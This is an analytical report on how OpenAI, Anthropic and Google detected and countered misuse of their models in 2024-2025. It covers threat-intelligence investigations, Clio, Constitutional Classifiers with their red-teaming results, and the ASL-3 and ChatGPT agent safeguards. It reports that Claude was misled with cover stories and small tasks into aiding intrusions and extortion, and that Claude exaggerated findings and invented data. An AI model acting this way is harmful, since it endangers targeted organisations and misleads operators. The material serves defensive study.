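1. Investigators receive a first signal. Of the 11 cases in the October report, seven began with information from outside OpenAI. Tips led to all three hacking groups, a Meta report led to Stop News, and research at Clemson University led to a network that posted about Rwanda's election. OpenAI's own investigators detected the other four. The 11 cases are only a sample, but they suggest that OpenAI still relied heavily on others, especially for finding hackers.
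2. They look for connected accounts. In May 2024, a source told OpenAI that SweetSpecter was sending its employees emails from a supposed ChatGPT user with a problem. Investigators examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts that used it too. Behaviour can also connect accounts. In a case published in 2025, the users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese business hours and seemed to type their prompts by hand.
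3. They work out what the users were doing. OpenAI used ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise SweetSpecter's conversations. The investigators then matched the requests to a list of techniques that Microsoft had proposed in February, so that other security teams could compare them with their own cases. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), its AI tools meant that the investigations in the May report took days instead of weeks or months.
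4. They check the findings against the outside world. If a model wrote a comment, investigators search for the same words on social media and see which account posted them. They also follow links. Doppelganger's posts on X contained odd addresses that seemed to be about solar panels, for instance, but redirected to websites that other researchers had already connected with the operation.
5. They decide how much to claim about who is responsible. OpenAI expresses its confidence in words such as "likely" and "suspected", without percentages, and sometimes relies on another organisation's judgement. It can also stop short of naming a group. In the 2025 report, one set of accounts wrote comments against Cai Xia that resembled Spamouflage's work. The same accounts had also written Spanish articles that appeared in Latin American news outlets, so OpenAI said only that the activity probably came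 from China.
6. They ban the accounts and share what they know. In August 2024, OpenAI told other companies about an Iranian operation called STORM-2035. Meta then confirmed that one of its Instagram accounts belonged to an Iranian campaign from 2021 that had targeted people in Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two before.

A ban can interrupt an operation, sometimes at a useful moment such as an election, without ending it. After OpenAI banned A2Z in early June, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting. Some returned in late August, and a few of their posts seemed to come from another company's AI. The people in Rwanda opened new ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI also banned. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how the operators of Stop News came back the following year and used other companies' tools to make videos.

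### Drafts without outcomes

OpenAI describes its position as intermediate because attackers usually come to its models after setting up email addresses and social media accounts, but before publishing posts or releasing malware. A social network sees the finished post and who responds to it, while a model developer may see the draft, the instructions used to produce it and other work by the same person.

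STORM-0817 asked for help while it was still developing its malware, so OpenAI could see which server the malware would connect to. A user behind STORM-2035 asked for an article claiming that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iranian operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI never found the article online, so a social network would probably not have known about it.

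The 2025 report describes an operation that OpenAI named Peer Review. Its operators, who were probably in China, used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media. They claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese security services. One user also wrote what appeared to be an end-of-year performance review, claiming to have produced phishing emails for clients.

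These documents may not be true, since people exaggerate in sales pitches and performance reviews, and OpenAI couldn't confirm the monitoring or the phishing. The tool's code mostly referred to a Meta model that anyone can run on their own computers, so OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone used the tool. In a fraudulent employment scheme that resembled North Korean ones, OpenAI could see the users write CVs, answer interview questions and invent excuses for avoiding video calls, but only a small part of the scheme went through its models.

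Much of what a developer sees is also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translating texts, changing code and building websites in a "gray zone", because such requests can be innocent or abusive depending on the context, so information from other companies is particularly valuable. Developers can also provide information to other companies. While investigating accounts with possible links to North Korea, OpenAI found web addresses from which the attackers planned to distribute malware. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now detect the malware.

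### Wider views of misuse

These reports describe only cases that one company chose to investigate and publish. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed a broader sample of about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. They used existing academic research and a qualitative reading of the incidents to produce a taxonomy of the tactics people use to cause harm with AI. They also examined people's possible motives and how they exploited tools that generate text, images, audio and video.

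A sample like this can cover tools from many developers, but it includes only misuse that someone noticed and reported. A faked video of a politician is likely to be reported, while a hacker's use of a private chat to debug malware may never be. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for showing what kinds of misuse exist than for estimating how common each is.

In December 2024, Anthropic introduced a way to study use of its own model without having staff read individual chats. The system is called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) describes two main protections: AI models remove personal details, and strict minimum sizes apply to the groups that analysts see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper about extracting private information from such systems, sets out the main steps:

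1. A model describes each chat briefly, for instance by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Clio groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It removes clusters that contain too few chats or users. The minimum might be 50 chats, for example.
4. Another model checks the summary of each remaining cluster for personal information and grades it from 1 (names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details).

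The original system also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that analysts can move from broad subjects to narrower ones.

Clustering can help find coordinated abuse. If 200 accounts each ask for slightly different praise of the same politician, their requests should end up close together, and an analyst could notice the pattern without opening a conversation. But the minimum cluster size that protects privacy can also hide a small operation. OpenAI banned only "a small number of accounts" in both the Spamouflage and IUVM cases, and a cluster with so few users might never reach an analyst. When a suspicious cluster does appear, its summary contains no names, so investigators have to go back to the accounts before they can ban anyone.

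## 2025: classifiers become a condition of releasing a model

The investigators of 2024 mostly acted after people had misused the models. That may be enough for spam, but banning someone does little good once they have instructions for a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in 2023 to hold back a sufficiently dangerous model until they had adequate safeguards. To release such a model, they needed a filter that could block dangerous answers before the user had read them.

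### From a written list to a filter

In January 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which describes a pair of classifiers that guard Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an amateur who wanted to build such a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

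The team builds the classifiers in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should block and allow. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, purifying or producing restricted chemicals. It allows explanations of common medicines, household products and school chemistry.
2. A version of Claude without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
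3. Software translates and rewords these examples to make them more varied, and a model invents new jailbreaks to add to them. The team also adds a large stock of harmless text, which it buys from contractors instead of taking it from customers' chats.
4. The team uses all this material to train two language models, one to judge requests and one to judge answers.

In 2022, Markov and colleagues needed people to label thousands of samples of real traffic. Anthropic could instead change a line in the constitution and generate new training data. The harmless entries on the list matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry may treat all chemistry as dangerous.

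### Scoring an unfinished answer

The input classifier evaluates a request as a whole. The output classifier has a harder task because chatbots display their answers as they write them, and users would notice a delay if it waited for the complete answer. The output classifier therefore estimates, after every *token* (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

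To train it, the team gives each example a label *y*, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. At each position *T′*, the classifier sees only the tokens up to that point and produces an estimate *p*. The training minimises this sum:

loss = λ · (error in predicting the next token) + Σ over all *T′* of (error of *p* at *T′*, compared with *y*)

The term with λ keeps the classifier a competent language model. The sum teaches it to recognise harmful answers early.

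There are two natural ways to define *p*. It could be the score at the current token, or the highest score so far. The highest score fits the real situation better, because once the system has stopped an answer it can't take the decision back. But it makes training unstable, since the classifier then learns from only one token at a time. The team therefore starts with the current score and gradually moves to the highest one:

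*p* = (1 − ω) · current score + ω · highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. Suppose the scores so far are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. Then *p* is 0.3 at the start of training, 0.5 halfway through the transition, and 0.7 at the end.

An answer could still reveal something dangerous before the classifier stops it. To check this, the team took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut off each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the user would already have seen harmful information.

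### What the attackers achieved

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice called *red-teaming*. It worked with HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who find security flaws, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten questions about CBRN weapons, explained how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

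A model graded the answers for relevant detail against those of a Claude model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more, which is help a real attacker would not get.

The participants submitted 113 reports after an estimated 4,720 hours of work, though the estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and nine reports had answers to more than six. When Anthropic required about as much detail as the model gave without safeguards, no report had answers to more than five, and the best participant answered six across several reports. One report at first seemed to contain all ten answers, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier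 had flagged a response.

Anthropic also tested a random tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| No refusal training | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rates without classifiers are probably low because participants changed many questions so much that even an unguarded model gave no useful answer. The comparison still suggests that refusal training alone did little against determined attackers.

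However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a version that needed less computation, using a smaller model, a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds, and tested it on questions about chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts, of kinds left out of the training data, from 86% to below 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 380,000 extra refusals in 100 million conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce answers.

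The headline figures therefore come from tests of different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused too many requests. The more practical version faced only automated attacks in the paper.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. They imagine a project in which every one of many steps must succeed. With an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step 95% of the time. With the classifiers, the attacker gets a detailed answer in 60% of cases and half the detail in the rest, which lowers the chance of completing each step to 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing the project falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. This result depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. The paper acknowledges that, in reality, people can ask again and correct their mistakes.

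A later public challenge showed that universal jailbreaks were possible. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past another early version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four answered all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. Their answers generally contained less detail than the unguarded model's, partly because the participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. But on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 points to 4.4.

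### Why a good classifier still needs help

When harm is rare, most of a classifier's alarms are false, as the earlier example with ten million requests showed. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 100 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A slower, more careful model then checks every flagged conversation and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

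| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the fast classifier | 95 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| After the careful check | about 86 | about 1,000 | about 8% |

This arrangement is called a *cascade*. It saves money because the careful model reads about 100,000 conversations instead of 100 million. It also removes most of the false alarms, but it misses about 14 of the 100 harmful conversations, up from five. It only works if the two models make different mistakes, because otherwise the careful model will confirm many of the fast one's errors.

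After the cascade, more than nine in ten alarms are still false. A developer might accept that when an alarm only blocks an answer, since the customer can rephrase the question, but it can't reasonably ban or report people over a single alarm. Account histories help because someone planning a weapon would probably ask dozens of questions over weeks. An innocent conversation has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm at both stages, so an innocent account would almost never collect several if the errors were random. They aren't random, however. A virologist may set off the same false alarm every day, and a long history of alarms would then make an innocent person look guiltier.

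This is why people have to make the hardest decisions. At ten minutes per case, reviewers would need almost 17,000 hours to go through the fast classifier's alarms. The careful check cuts that to about 180 hours, which a small team of specialists can handle.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires these protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established whether Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some relevant tests. The company left open the possibility of removing the protections if further tests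 showed they were unnecessary.

After releasing the previous model, Anthropic had decided to prepare the protections before it knew whether it would need them. It wanted them ready in time and expected to learn from using them. This suggests the company did more than wait for its own rule to apply. But it also had a commercial reason to prepare, since it might otherwise have had to delay a release.

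Constitutional Classifiers were the central protection. At first they covered only biological weapons, a narrower scope than the CBRN threshold. Anthropic added several other measures:

- Slower classifiers examined conversations afterwards. They could be more accurate because no user was waiting for them, but they couldn't stop an answer.
- Outside researchers could earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.
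- Threat-intelligence firms searched forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- Organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions from some of the classifiers, so that legitimate scientists could continue their work.

When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can ask a model to write many variations of it and train the classifier on them. The company tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, divided by date. Training on variations of the older prompts cut the success rate of the newer ones from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, though putting it into use could take days.

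Before the release, Anthropic tested a near-final version of the classifiers on 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. The system blocked 99.7%. It also blocked 98.3% of the prompts that had succeeded in earlier red-teaming, compared with 93.1% for the version that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. Both tests covered only attacks Anthropic already knew about.

Anthropic's policy required a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it, and the strength of the protections depended on how the company interpreted that rule. Anthropic took it to require significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others might read it more strictly. It expected effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. A stricter reader could object that even one day in ten is 36 days a year. Anthropic's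 reply is that an amateur would need help for weeks or months, and that most jailbreaks also make the answers worse. It admitted that its protection was weaker against someone who needed only a little help.

Shortly before the release, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic also amended the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the model. The amended standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described the revision as minor. It did not affect the classifiers, but a stolen model would run without them. The episode shows that a company can change a promise just before it has to keep it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* called the question of which measures to apply "far from solved".

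Safeguards staff also influenced releases that had nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic's tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer showed that the tool could help people produce and send spam. Before launching it, the company developed new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. No capability threshold required these measures, so they are better evidence than the Opus 4 release that Anthropic valued safeguards work for its own sake.

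### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI reached the same point two months later, on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, meaning the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and acted as a precaution. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an internal advisory group concluded that OpenAI's safeguards did so.

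OpenAI divides requests about biology into three categories. No user may receive help that serves only to make weapons. Detailed practical help with modifying or growing dangerous organisms can serve vaccine research as well as weapons, so the model should refuse it to ordinary users. The model may give anyone general explanations. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, training alone produced a safe answer 87.9% of the time, which left the rest to other safeguards.

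The most important of these is a two-stage monitor, which resembles the cascade in the example:

1. A fast classifier decides whether a text concerns biology. It reads the user's messages, the model's exchanges with outside tools and the final answer.
2. If the text does concern biology, a slower reasoning model decides which category it belongs to and whether the user may see it.

In OpenAI's test, the fast classifier found 96% of the texts about biology, and 73.7% of the texts it passed on to the reasoning model were about biology. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and earlier misses. It caught 83.8% of the dangerous texts, and 64.7% of the texts it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous texts even though this meant blocking some harmless ones.

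These figures don't apply directly to real traffic. The reasoning model would probably catch a larger share of dangerous texts there, because most would be easier to recognise than those in the test. But dangerous texts are much rarer in real traffic, so a smaller share of the texts it flags might be dangerous.

OpenAI combined the monitor with action against accounts. Automated systems and reviewers with expertise in biological threats looked for users who were trying to develop a weapon, and OpenAI could take its usual steps of banning them or referring them to the police. To test the process, the company treated two days of red-teamers' traffic as if it came from ordinary users. All the active red-teamers were queued for human review, and the reviewers banned them. This is encouraging, but red-teamers attack a system openly and often, so the test doesn't show whether OpenAI would notice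 a patient user who asked only a few dangerous questions. It also doesn't show how many scientists OpenAI would ban by mistake.

OpenAI also tested whether people without a background in biology could get useful help past the safeguards. Participants took hour-long quizzes about two biological agents, one quiz with ordinary search engines and one with ChatGPT agent available as well. The average score for one biological agent was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For the other, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent had no large effect, but it had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a smaller one remains possible. An hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months OpenAI believes an attacker would need.

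In August 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning models the same way. The *GPT-5* system card explains that OpenAI reused the monitor from ChatGPT agent and therefore didn't test it again. That is reasonable for the monitor itself, but a new model may phrase dangerous answers in ways the old tests didn't include.

GPT-5 created a new problem because it was the first "High" model that OpenAI offered through its API, where thousands of people using one company's app may all reach OpenAI through that company's account. OpenAI introduced an optional label, called a safety identifier, that lets the company show which requests come from the same person. OpenAI can then block that person without cutting off everyone else. If a company refuses to use the label and its traffic repeatedly includes harmful biology requests, OpenAI may withdraw the company's access. OpenAI may also hold back an answer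 to a user it has already flagged until the monitor has finished checking the answer.

OpenAI also screened answers to customers with zero data retention, although it didn't store them. It could react to a dangerous answer at once, but without stored answers it had more difficulty correcting a false alarm or noticing a pattern over several weeks.

### Google's early warning

Google took a similar step that summer. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and sets an early-warning threshold below each, to give the company time to prepare. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer on hard problems, had reached the early-warning threshold for help with CBRN weapons. Google released the model to paying subscribers with safeguards in place.

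Shah and colleagues had set out Google DeepMind's general approach earlier that year, which combines tests for dangerous abilities with safety training, monitoring, limits on who can use the model and protection against theft. Their paper describes a strategy, so it doesn't give error rates for a working filter.

### How the companies' measures compare

All three companies acted before they had shown that a model was truly dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published enough detail for a closer comparison of what they had in place at launch:

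| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Biological weapons, under a threshold that covers all CBRN weapons | Biology, under a threshold that also covers chemical weapons |
| Blocking | Classifiers for requests and answers, which can stop an answer partway | A topic classifier, then a reasoning model, for requests, tool use and answers |
| Account action | Warnings and closures under its general rules; exemptions for vetted users | Bans after expert review; police in extreme cases; a planned programme for vetted users |
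| Main published figures | Share of known attacks blocked, hours needed to find a jailbreak, time needed to fix one | Share of dangerous texts caught, share of alarms that were correct |

Google's early warning applied to CBRN weapons in general. For customers of the Gemini API, its account action follows the sequence described earlier.

Anthropic disclosed more about how attackers had fared, while OpenAI disclosed more about its monitor's errors. Anthropic wrote that it had reduced false positives "significantly" between research and release, but gave no figure with that claim. Both companies published shortened versions of internal reports and left out details that might help attackers. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't fully check the conclusion that the safeguards were good enough.

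In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called ChatGPT agent's "High" classification a significant step. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the publication Transformer as saying that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". *ChatGPT Agent*, a review by the creator of a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had the security controls that a "High" model was supposed to have. The reviewer added that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it did.

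The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledged that the company's assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon. Scientists face unnecessary refusals if those assumptions are too pessimistic, but a company may release a dangerous model without the classifiers if they are too optimistic.

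The approach soon spread beyond biology. OpenAI applied "High" safeguards for cybersecurity to a general-purpose model for the first time in March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By then, researchers were also trying to reduce the computing power needed to run classifiers on every conversation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) proposed more efficient designs.

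## 2025: reports on AI agents used for intrusion and extortion

The new classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI relied on for their 2025 releases guarded against biological weapons. Stopping hackers still depended heavily on investigators, whose findings changed considerably during the year. In January, Google described state hackers who used a chatbot for research and writing. In November, Anthropic described an AI *agent* that had broken into companies and government agencies. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long series of steps.

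### Still mostly research and writing

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers how state-backed hackers and influence operations used Gemini. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini but had not found new techniques with it. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) lists their usual requests: reconnaissance, research into software flaws, and written content. Google called the attempted jailbreaks basic because they relied on publicly available prompts.

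Google later summed up these findings as mostly "productivity gains". OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about its own models in 2024. The agreement is some evidence for the conclusion because the two companies see different users, though neither had a commercial reason to present its model as dangerous.

In a March 2025 report, Anthropic exposed the business mentioned earlier that ran fake social media personas for political clients. OpenAI used the details to link the operation to the people behind A2Z, the network it had banned in 2024. Neither company could have made the connection from its own records alone, which is a good reason to publish such cases in detail.

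In March, hackers were still using Claude in fairly simple ways. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that they were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to build malware or phishing messages.

### OpenAI's June and October reports

In June, OpenAI described 10 cases from the previous three months, four of which probably originated in China. Most of these cases resembled those of 2024. For example, OpenAI connected one operation to a marketing company in the Philippines that had posted thousands of short comments, mostly praising President Marcos or criticising his vice-president. None of the comments OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares, and OpenAI put the operation in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale.

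OpenAI could sometimes check what users told the model, as it did with an operation it named Sneer Review. The operators, who were probably in China, generated 220 comments for a video that made a false accusation against a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments on TikTok, most of which probably came from the operation. The operators had also used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they ran their accounts. The accounts' behaviour closely matched this description, which made the review more credible than a document OpenAI couldn't compare with anything outside ChatGPT.

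OpenAI also found more fraudulent job applicants whose methods resembled those of North Korean schemes. A core group automated CV writing, while apparent contractors filled in applications. OpenAI said it couldn't independently assess whether the schemes succeeded. Two months later, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a later stage of such schemes, in which North Korean workers used Claude to keep jobs at technology companies. The workers seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without it. Anthropic found many of their accounts by following up on public reports and private tips.

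By October, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, though this counts only the cases it chose to publish. The October report includes three hacking cases:

- Russian-speaking criminals tried to develop programs that steal passwords and control other people's computers. The model refused direct requests, so they asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could assemble elsewhere.
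- Korean-speaking users worked on malware and phishing emails. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI found this consistent with North Korean hackers but did not make its own attribution.
- Chinese-speaking users wrote phishing emails and improved their tools. Their activity overlapped with groups that two other security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, were tracking. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

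OpenAI found no new tactics in these cases and no evidence that its models had given the hackers new offensive abilities. As in 2024, it couldn't verify what the hackers did outside ChatGPT.

### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's August report describes how a person the company calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to carry out attacks. Claude Code is a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands on a user's computer. Within a month, the operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

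The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included a cover story about authorised security testing and preferred attack methods. Claude Code then scanned thousands of internet-facing systems for weaknesses, helped the extortionist get into networks and collect passwords, and disguised malware as ordinary software. When security products detected the malware, it suggested new disguises.

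The extortionist threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them, as traditional ransomware does. Claude Code sorted the stolen records and used the victims' financial data to suggest how much to demand. It also wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and threats suited to each victim's industry. Most of the demands that Anthropic describes were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though it says some were higher. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

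Unlike in the 2024 cases, Claude made some of the decisions, such as how to enter a network and which data to take. Anthropic concluded that one person could now have the impact of a criminal team. That is plausible for someone attacking many organisations at once, but Anthropic didn't compare the operation with what the same person could have done without AI. The instructions and ransom notes printed in the report are simulated examples, which illustrate the method but aren't evidence that it was used.

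Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical indicators with selected partners. As a result of the investigation, it also began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and added another detection method to its routine enforcement.

### Malware that calls a model

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on malware that calls an AI model while it is running. Ordinary malware usually carries its instructions with it, so security software can look for code it has seen before. If the malware instead asks a model for instructions on each victim's computer, the code may be different every time. Google listed five kinds of malware with new AI features, not all of which call a model:

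| Malware | Use of AI | Status, according to Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Asks a model for commands that collect documents and information about the computer | Seen in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets | Seen in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead security software that uses AI | Seen in operations |
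| PROMPTFLUX | Asks Gemini to rewrite the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Asks a model for scripts that steal or encrypt files | Experimental |

PROMPTFLUX attracted attention because it was meant to keep changing its own code, but its author had switched off the self-updating function in samples Google examined. Google found that it couldn't yet break into a device or network. PROMPTSTEAL was less ambitious but more important, because APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, had reported the same malware under another name.

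The two cases also show that a single developer can control only some of this misuse. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX and strengthened Gemini against similar requests. Better safeguards on Gemini could not have stopped PROMPTSTEAL, which used a different model, Qwen, through Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens.

Google wrote that AI abuse had entered a "new operational phase", but most of the other cases in its report still resembled those of January. It found no breakthrough in influence operations, for example. Some hackers also undermined their own operations by using AI. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

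### GTG-1002

A week later, on 13 November, Anthropic announced what it believed was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the attack "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

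The full report, also called Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), states that the company's investigation confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. It describes the work roughly as follows:

1. A person entered a target into software that the group had built. The software divided the attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude Code.
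2. Claude examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in. A person reviewed the findings before approving an attack.
3. Once inside, Claude collected login details and tested where they worked. A person authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.
4. Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by its value to an intelligence service. A person approved the final selection of data to steal.
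5. Claude kept records throughout, so that the operators could stop and resume an attack or pass it to colleagues. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

Claude's refusal training should have prevented this. The attackers got around it by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity companies that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also gave Claude only one small task at a time, such as checking whether a password works, which is normal work for a security tester.

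Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six key decisions in each attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, or about 1% to 14% of the total working time.

However, the percentage depends on what counts as work. CyberScoop quotes Klein as saying that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that people had to do it. People also chose the targets and connected Claude to the hacking tools. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about 10, but he said it was not fully automatic. "80–90%" is a reasonable estimate of Claude's share of the routine steps once an attack had begun, but it doesn't measure how much less skill the group needed.

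Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September because the attack continued long enough to trigger its systems, but it does not state how long the attackers had been active by then. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress that the group had at first used a sophisticated network of infrastructure to avoid detection (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected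 organisations and worked with the authorities. It also used Claude to help analyse the data, improved its classifiers for hacking and began building prototypes of systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

OpenAI's October finding of no new tactics and Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 describe different kinds of use, although they seem to contradict each other. The Russian-speaking criminals in OpenAI's report took code from ChatGPT and ran it elsewhere. GTG-1002 had Claude Code operate the tools directly, so Anthropic could observe much more of the attack. The attackers still mostly used familiar open-source programs, but the speed and scale at which a model could combine them were new.

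### The argument over the evidence

Many security researchers found Anthropic's account unconvincing. The most concrete complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which independent researchers could have used to look for links to known Chinese groups. An information security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could detect the techniques it described.

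Klein replied, in comments to CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to give them to the general public. OpenAI's October report also mentions sharing indicators with industry partners. This helps the organisations that receive the information, some of which may be able to check parts of the story, but smaller organisations outside the agreements don't benefit and readers can't tell what the partners concluded. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information.

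Beaumont's second point, about existing detection, is a weaker criticism of the main claim, because attackers with ordinary tools are still a larger problem if they can try 30 targets at once. But it matters for the advice that follows from the case. If existing products detect these tools, many organisations would gain more from using those products properly than from buying new protection against AI.

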